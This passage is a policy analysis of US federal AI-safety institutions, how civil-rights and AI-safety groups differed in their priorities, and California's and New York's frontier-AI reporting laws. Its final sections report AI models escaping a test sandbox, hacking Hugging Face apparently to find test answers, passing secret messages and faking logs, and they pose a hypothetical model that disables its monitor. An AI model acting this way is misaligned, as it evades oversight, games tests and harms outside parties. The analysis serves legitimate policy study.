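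The center also lacked stable leadership. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration had first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it. He lasted only days in April 2026. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over later that month and resigned in July, as the Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while keeping that job.

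The center was renamed again in the autumn, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". By 30 September, NIST's page on all its AI work, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. Unlike the first renaming, this one does not seem to have come with a published change of mission.

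| | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly | Arvind Raman, acting |
| Staff | About 30 | No published figure |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million, from the 2024 appropriation | $10 million |
| Developers with announced testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
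| Power to demand a model or block its release | None | None |
| Own public reports on models | Yes | Stopped |

The American center's budget had hardly changed while its work had grown. The British institute has about eight times as much money, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to increase the American center's funding.

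According to the same report, from 8 November, officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen at once, but the halt to publication makes the first worry more serious, because outsiders who never see the original findings cannot tell whether anyone has altered them.

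### Security testing and work on bias

National-security testing clearly survived, and it grew in the number of developers involved. The people who predicted the institute's closure in February 2025 were wrong. There is more evidence for the concerns about expertise and independence: the director changed repeatedly, an unknown number of staff left, and an order on frontier testing put other agencies in charge.

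Work on bias fared worse, although the institute had never done much of it. Its published tests of Claude and o1 concerned dangerous abilities and safeguards. It did not audit the résumé scorers and tenant-screening programs that civil-rights groups complained about, most of which are not frontier models. In the spring of 2025, the government stopped encouraging consortium members to study discrimination. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, which treats harmful bias as a risk that organizations should manage, was still on its website in September 2026, despite the administration's call to remove references to diversity and equity.

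This shift had causes beyond Trump's revocation. The British government made much the same choice, though its politics were quite different. Meyer noted that in February 2025 Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation.

The meaning of "bias" also changed at the American center. To test for ideological bias, an evaluator might ask a model about Taiwan and check whether it repeats the Chinese government's position. A test for discrimination would involve giving the model the same résumé many times under names associated with different racial groups and comparing the scores. The center tested DeepSeek's models for ideological bias. The agreements it announced in May 2026 are for national-security testing, so they give it no particular reason to test for discrimination.

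## Where the two communities' priorities differed

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) inviting the public to propose priority actions for the AI Action Plan that Trump's replacement order required. NITRD, the federal research-coordination program that helped run the consultation, posted 10,068 responses. Civil-rights and AI safety organizations responded to the same request within days of each other in March, so their comments are unusually good evidence of how their priorities compared.

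The comments were also meant to persuade the White House, which wanted ideas for sustaining American dominance in AI without burdensome requirements. Most groups argued that their proposals would help. Even the Greenlining Institute, which advocates for communities of color, argued in its *Comment Letter* that the country could not lead the world in AI "without first getting it right at home". A group that left a subject out may have thought it unimportant, or may have expected the administration to dislike it.

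### What each group asked for

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) wrote jointly with the Japanese American Citizens League and the National Consumer Law Center. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), which works on both sets of issues, commented separately. On the safety side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made 26 recommendations, and Van Beek (2025) wrote *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* for the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, summarized its proposals in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

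| Organization | Listed first | On discrimination | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Fair Housing Alliance | Civil-rights and human-rights protections | Regular impact assessments, independent audits, fairness measures | Keep the AI Safety Institute; watch the security risks of open models |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | More voluntary standards from NIST | Agencies should test their systems for bias | NIST's standards should cover weapons risks as well as current harms |
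| Americans for Responsible Innovation | An AI Safety Institute with a stronger national-security role | Nothing | Weapons safeguards, cyberdefense, security at AI companies |
| Future of Life Institute | A moratorium on AI that could escape human control | Only ideological and anti-religious bias | Off-switches, export controls, incident reports |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Control of the supply of advanced chips | Nothing in its summary | Stronger frontier reporting; better intelligence on foreign AI |

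The National Fair Housing Alliance went into the most detail on discrimination. It wanted the government to collect data on the effects of AI systems at least once a year and to encourage deployers to look for "less discriminatory algorithms", which are as accurate as the existing program but have less disparate impact. For example, two credit models might predict repayment equally well and each approve 70 of 100 white applicants, but one approves 50 of 100 Black applicants and the other approves 60. The first approves Black applicants at 71 percent of the white rate, and the second at 86 percent. A lender using the first model will find the second only if it looks for alternatives.

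The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies (2025), a think tank on Black economic and political life, was more concerned about jobs. It noted that 44 percent of Black households could not support themselves for three months without income, compared with 16 percent of white households, so losing a job to automation would do more damage to Black households. The center asked federal agencies to assess likely job losses before automating work. It also cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the claim that 22.5 percent of Black workers in transportation and warehousing face a high risk of displacement, but this figure is doubtful because the cited table gives the racial makeup of each industry and does not estimate that risk.

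Americans for Responsible Innovation devoted its first nine recommendations to national security. It wanted AI companies with government contracts to prove that their models had robust safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. None of its recommendations addressed discrimination, although the remaining ones covered subjects as varied as drug discovery, scams against older people, battery chemistry and vocational training.

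The organization also did not ask Trump to restore frontier reporting, its own community's main loss. It proposed only a voluntary, confidential system through which developers could tell policymakers about dangerous AI behavior. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund went further by asking for stronger reporting requirements.

Van Beek had spent 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, by then the Senate's Republican majority leader, and wrote for a Republican White House. His first heading was about protecting the presidency from "an out-of-control AI or rival authority". He wanted every advanced system to have an off-switch that would trigger automatically if the system behaved dangerously and that only a human could reset. The most capable systems would also have a dead-man's switch, which shuts a machine down unless someone keeps signaling that it may run. He also proposed that companies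 report critical security incidents within 72 hours. His one suggestion for the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division was that it help monitor protections for religious freedom.

Unexpectedly, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, defended the AI Safety Institute's existing role more firmly than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a leading safety group. The alliance wanted the institute to stay independent and well funded, while the fund suggested that the government might redirect it toward enforcing export controls. The alliance did, however, credit the institute with setting "clear regulatory standards", which it never had the power to do.

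### Different harms and different evidence

The National Fair Housing Alliance focused on software that landlords, lenders and insurers already used, such as tenant screening and automated home valuation. Because the harm occurs when a deployer applies the software to people, the alliance wanted checks on deployers as well as developers. The safety groups concentrated on a handful of developers because they believed a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, for instance if someone steals it.

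Both communities would be interested in a bank that builds a loan assistant on a frontier model. A safety tester would want to check the underlying model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other companies' software. A civil-rights auditor would want the bank's decisions on several hundred applicants, broken down by race and sex. The model could pass the safety test and still treat Black applicants worse, and fair treatment of every applicant would not rule out the model being capable of a serious cyberattack.

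The groups also differed on who should receive information about AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted frontier developers to inform the government in confidence, and it wanted intelligence agencies to help those developers protect their models from foreign spies. Confidential reporting could serve its national-security purpose without telling people affected by AI decisions, such as rejected borrowers, anything. The National Fair Housing Alliance wanted key data made public and wanted users to know when they were dealing with AI. In a July 2026 letter to a commission of House Democrats, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked for a private right of action, which would let people bring their own lawsuits over harm.

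The civil-rights case rests largely on harms that have already happened. The Leadership Conference's letter cited programs that recommended excluding qualified Black and Latino renters and programs that wrongly ended disabled people's benefits. Such cases prove that the harm is real but not how common it is, and the owners of some of the software may have changed it since.

Safety organizations cannot wait for a similar record of catastrophes, so they rely on forecasts and capability tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in March 2025 that frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesize deadly pathogens "within the next few years". Such a forecast can be wrong about timing, and a test can show what a model can do but not whether anyone will use it that way.

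These methods respond to a similar problem. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* argues that many AI systems are so opaque that outsiders cannot tell whether the systems use race or another protected characteristic, and that the law should therefore look at effects. Capability testers face the same opacity and also judge a model by what it does.

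### Opposing the administration or working with it

Safety groups adapted their language to the new administration more than civil-rights groups did. Van Beek promised AI "free from ideological agendas", echoing Trump's order. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights made no such concession when the government asked for ideas on AI research in April 2025. In *Leadership Conference Comments to National Science Foundation on National AI R&D Strategy*, it and the National Fair Housing Alliance insisted that the strategy be "centered on civil rights, equity, and the protection of historically marginalized communities".

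Many civil-rights groups nevertheless tried to work with the administration. In its comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology relied on two orders and a memorandum from Trump's first term, though it criticized the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, for apparently using AI without transparency. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law tried to reach Trump officials within days of the inauguration. It wanted to show them data on AI bias that it had already given to the major 2024 presidential campaigns, according to Ryan's *The Threat That Unregulated AI Poses To Civil Rights and National Security*. The group's president, Damon Hewitt, said the priority had not changed but the strategy would. In November 2025, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) and its allies were still sending the White House comments and commending it for seeking input.

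### Replies to the finished plan

Trump released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 with three executive orders. One, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that could distort a model's answers.

Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replied the same day, "There is no such thing as woke AI." Montoya-Boyer said the real difference was between AI that discriminates and AI that works, and called the order "a license to discriminate for profit". That was an exaggeration, because the order covered language models that the government bought, and employers and lenders still had to obey anti-discrimination law. A more modest and stronger objection is that a company that sells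 to the government might stop correcting racial bias in its models for fear that an official would consider the correction ideological.

The ACLU raised a related concern about the plan's proposal to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Cody Venzke, one of its lawyers, said the changes "could preclude AI developers from considering discriminatory and unfair harms". The framework is voluntary, so an edit could not stop developers from considering these harms, but it would remove one reason to do so. *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, objected to the plan's instruction that the Federal Trade Commission review Biden-era enforcement and set aside actions that "unduly burden AI innovation". Both organizations also condemned the plan's pressure on states that regulate AI.

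EPIC and many other groups answered with a "People's AI Action Plan". EPIC counted more than 90 supporters, while Kerr (2025), in *The real winners from Trump's 'AI action plan'*, counted more than 100 labor, environmental, civil-rights and academic groups. The groups said that lobbyists for technology and oil companies should not write the rules, and asked for "relief from the tech monopolies". Van Beek had similarly urged stronger antitrust enforcement in March to prevent a few companies from dominating AI.

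Some safety researchers were much more pleased. The March comment from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), had focused on trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and adapting as the technology changed. When IAPS published its researchers' reactions to the plan in July, Joe O'Brien welcomed a new center for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had regretted the end of the compute threshold in January, titled his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. Kerr reported that Anthropic and other companies praised the plan.

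The plan's content explains much of this difference. It supported government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, screening of DNA orders and research into controlling AI systems, and it proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips. Safety organizations had asked for several of these measures in March. The civil-rights groups had asked for mandatory impact assessments and audits for discrimination. The plan included neither, and it proposed weakening a document those groups relied on.

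### How separate the research fields are

AI ethics researchers, who study subjects such as bias and surveillance, also work fairly separately from AI safety researchers. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields.

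Some separation would appear even if authors chose their collaborators at random. Half of all pairs would come from the same field if the two fields were equal in size, and 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²) would if one field were four times as large as the other. A figure above 80 percent is higher than both. The concentration of links is more worrying, since much of the contact could end if a few people changed jobs or research topics. But the study covers authors at technical conferences, and lobbyists and lawyers may cooperate more or less than these authors do.

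### What each side says about the other

Critics of AI safety have long argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harm. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the risks of language models, made this argument in 2023 in reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing with automated systems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that year that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be reckless too.

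Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the criticism in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed some people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI and others headlines about its immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers worry less about one risk when they worry more about another. It is weaker evidence about officials, who have limited staff and must choose what to work on.

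The AI Safety Institute's record partly supports the critics. The government kept testing for national-security risks but stopped encouraging its research partners to work on discrimination. The safety groups did not ask for this change, and the administration had its own political reasons for it. But the safety groups' comments left out discrimination, so they gave the administration no reason to think that people worried about catastrophic risk would object.

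The opposite criticism is that rules on bias do not reduce the most serious dangers. Davis (2025), a private commenter, asked the administration for a well-funded AI Safety Institute and mandatory frontier reporting, and distinguished the technical work of building secure AI from "the passing political fads of the moment". He was right on the narrow point that the problems are different, since an audit of a résumé scorer will not show whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen.

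The Center for Democracy & Technology gave the best answer in the March comments. It wanted NIST's standards to cover future weapons risks as well as privacy violations, discrimination and systems that do not work. It said biased police software can send investigators after the wrong person, wasting time and endangering that person's liberty. This example shows that discrimination is often a failure of reliability, which safety groups say they care about. It does not show that discrimination is as dangerous as a pandemic, but a government can act on both without ranking them equally.

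### Common ground

Neither community trusts companies to check their own work. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) described current AI as "fundamentally insecure and unreliable", and Government Technology, a trade publication, reported that the center wanted third-party national-security audits of advanced AI. The National Fair Housing Alliance wanted independent audits to look for civil-rights violations. The auditors would need different skills and data, but both kinds of audit would work only if companies gave outsiders enough access to find problems.

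By 2026 some civil-rights groups were trying to get AI testing standards to cover discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance complained in *Civil Rights Standards Are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (2026) that NIST's guidance on evaluating AI was "rife with omission of civil rights principles". The alliance and its partners, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked NIST to require tests for disparate impact and intentional discrimination, and to encourage separate benchmarks for fields such as housing.

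It was mainly the safety groups that asked for whistleblower protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to protect employees who reported dangerous activity through proper channels, even when it was not clearly illegal. Van Beek proposed a secure platform for confidential reports, with safeguards against retaliation. The National Fair Housing Alliance did not ask for a whistleblower law, although a broad enough one could also protect an engineer who discovered that a hiring program was rejecting disabled applicants.

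The two sides were also closer on jobs than their other priorities suggest. Van Beek wanted the Labor Department to track AI's effects on employment in each state. The Joint Center wanted similar information about Black workers and other vulnerable groups. Axios reported that Liz Shuler rejected a "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights when the AFL-CIO published its AI principles that October.

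In July 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the Leadership Conference's letter to the House Democrats, along with the AFL-CIO, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others. The letter asked Congress to make AI developers and deployers legally liable for disparate impact, and to require bias testing with independent audits. It did not ask for frontier reporting or mention catastrophic risk. Sixteen months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had made 26 recommendations without mentioning discrimination. Its priorities may have changed, or it may have been more willing to raise the subject with Democrats than with Trump.

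## Frontier reporting in California and New York law

California enacted the first state law on frontier models eight months after the revocation. It requires developers to publish their safety policies and report certain serious incidents to the state. New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. AI safety organizations regained some of the reporting they had lost at the federal level, and gained public disclosure, which Biden's reporting requirement had not provided. But the campaign for state legislation had begun while his order was still in force. In the California law's first big test, in the summer of 2026, a state official said an incident fell below the reporting threshold.

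### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's main bills on frontier models. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the news site Mission Local, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to keep a means of shutting them down, and to hire outside auditors every year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

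Eight of California's members of Congress objected to the bill in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In a message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

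Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) the following June. According to *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the report outlined an approach in which the state lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions and gives public bodies the power to check it.

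Wiener credited the experts when he expanded a second bill, SB 53, in July 2025, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a release from his office. Analysts for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill had no shutdown requirement, and its final version had no mandatory audits. An earlier version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer without new legislation. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

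A late change made the bill slightly stricter. The committee's analysis of an earlier version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### What California requires

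The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Biden's order did not mention. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model.

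Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An independent startup that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would not qualify as large, but it would still have to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

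A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, protects the model's weights and uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

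The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company can write a weak framework and change it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it must follow whatever framework is in place, and misleading the public about its compliance is also a violation. Before 2026, these frameworks were voluntary commitments.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover racial discrimination by a hiring program, even if the program rejects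 a million people.

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke such behavior.

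Only the fourth kind covers a near miss. The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

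In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) objected that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who trains models but has no formal responsibility for safety might well be excluded. That engineer could still report a violation of the law under California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place, so the gap matters more when a danger is serious but not illegal.

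Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under that law. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### New York's law

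New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finalized SB 53. That version was much tougher than the final law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and it carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers replaced much of the act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also dropped a rule that had limited the act to models whose computing cost more than $100 million.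 New York now uses a company's revenue instead to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in several respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and METR (2026) notes that their frameworks must be more detailed. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can write binding rules, whereas California's technology department can only recommend legislative changes. Large developers must register with the office and help fund it.

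The RAISE Act is weaker than California's law on whistleblowers. MultiState points out that the final version has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety. The final version also does not require audits.

### The state laws beside the 2023 order

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
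|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; lower for biological models; large computing clusters also covered | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| Content | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results, location and power of clusters | Safety framework, release reports, internal-use risk summaries, critical incidents | Much the same, with a more detailed framework and company registration |
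| Recipient | Commerce Department | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publicity | Confidential | Frameworks and release reports are public, with redactions; incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests | Frameworks and release reports are public, with redactions |
| Deadline for incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
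| Enforcement | Criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act for willful refusal | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Neither state requires a company to announce a large training run in advance, which was the part of federal reporting the safety organizations valued most. They also require only summaries of what the company assessed and found, not full red-team results. But the order had no rule on incidents and no protection for whistleblowers, and almost everything companies reported under it stayed secret. Customers and rival researchers therefore learn more under the state laws than they did under the order, though national-security officials would learn less.

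### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it in both states. On Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model, while doing programming work inside the company, switched off the software that monitored it and falsified records of its actions. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. No one is hurt, but the model is good at cyberattacks, and the company concludes that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

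Under SB 53 this is an incident of the fourth kind. The company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 16 March, giving its date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If the engineers also find that the model has broken into a hospital's power controls and put patients in imminent danger, the company must alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday 2 March.

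New York's deadline would be Thursday 4 March. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the 72 hours start from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In Hochul's earlier signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they started when the company determined that an incident had occurred. If the engineers strongly suspected an incident on Monday but the company took a week to confirm it, the choice of starting point would move the deadline by a week.

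Biden's order set no deadline for reporting such an event. Under the Commerce Department's unfinished rule, the next quarterly notice would have been due on 15 April, and the company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, so officials might not have heard about the incident until mid-May. As of December 2026, no federal law on frontier models would require the company to report it.

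Neither state would require the company to tell the public about the incident.

### Whether the revocation led to these laws

The timing is strong evidence that the revocation did not start the campaign for state laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, seven months after the Commerce Department sent developers its compulsory survey, so supporters wanted a state law even with federal reporting in place. Newsom also sought the experts' help in September 2024, before Trump won the election.

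Newsom had already said in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did not act. He was concerned about the lack of a federal statute, and there was none under Biden either. SB 53 begins with 16 legislative findings, none of which mentions Biden's order or its revocation. The stated reason for compulsory reporting is that developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and not always sufficient.

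Still, the change in Washington made state action easier to argue for, as Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted the week of the revocation. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, the Future of Privacy Forum reported, and said this mattered more because the country had no comprehensive federal policy. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the federal government was lagging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that several states moved toward similar rules on frontier models even as the federal government opposed such rules.

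California would probably have passed something like SB 53 even if Biden's order had survived, because Wiener was committed to a second attempt and Newsom had commissioned the plan for it. It is less clear whether New York would have acted, since its bill appeared only after the revocation. If federal rules return, SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

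### Who supported them

In California, organizations as well as legislators can sponsor a bill, meaning they propose it and campaign for it. The legislature's analysis lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the sponsors of SB 53. The first two work on the risks of advanced AI, while the third focuses mainly on incomes and corporate power. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

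The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women had earlier urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. SB 53 also gave unions and consumer groups a small role through CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Of the 14 people planning the cluster, three must represent labor organizations whose members AI affects, and another three must come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

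None of the large civil-rights organizations that objected to the revocation sponsored SB 53. The bill offered them little because its definition of risk leaves out discrimination.

### Cost, patchwork and weak thresholds

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complained that the California and New York bills would put developers "under a regulatory microscope" and drive innovation elsewhere. The cost to the industry as a whole is likely small. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says that only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds. Most leading developers already published safety frameworks, and California accepts the system cards they release with new models as transparency reports. The objection is stronger against later additions such as compulsory audits, which require companies to pay outsiders and give them access to their systems.

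Opponents also warned of a patchwork, in which each state would impose different rules on the same model. So far the states have mostly copied one another. The IAPP called New York's amendment a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. Within California, SB 53 overrides any new city and county rules on the subject. A developer can meet both the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. Compliance would be harder if the two states required incompatible safeguards, but neither law prescribes specific ones. Some members of Congress still prefer national rules. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate.

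Newsom had criticized SB 1047's thresholds for covering only the largest models, yet the successor he signed also reserves most duties for companies with large revenues. A small, efficient model can therefore be dangerous yet fall outside the law. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers might later pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to legislate again. From 1 January 2027, the technology department must review the definitions every year.

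Safety advocates objected more to how much harm has to occur before a company must report it, and the events of 2026 supported them.

### California's first year

Outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports California has received, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

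In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53, saying OpenAI had done so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behavior in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not applied them. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The disagreement exposed a weakness in the law, which is that companies benefit from vague wording because they write the frameworks they have to obey.

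In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company. According to KQED, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models ran in a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

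At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is less clear. KQED wrote that the law excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception against the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow spoke before that report came out. One can reasonably argue that if the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI should have told the state about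 it. No court appears to have considered the question.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. New York's original bill might have covered it too. According to Mondaq's summary of that version, reportable events included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. New York dropped that broader approach when it aligned its law with California's.

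A faster deadline alone would not have given anyone early warning, because the deadline starts only when a developer discovers what its models have done. According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November.

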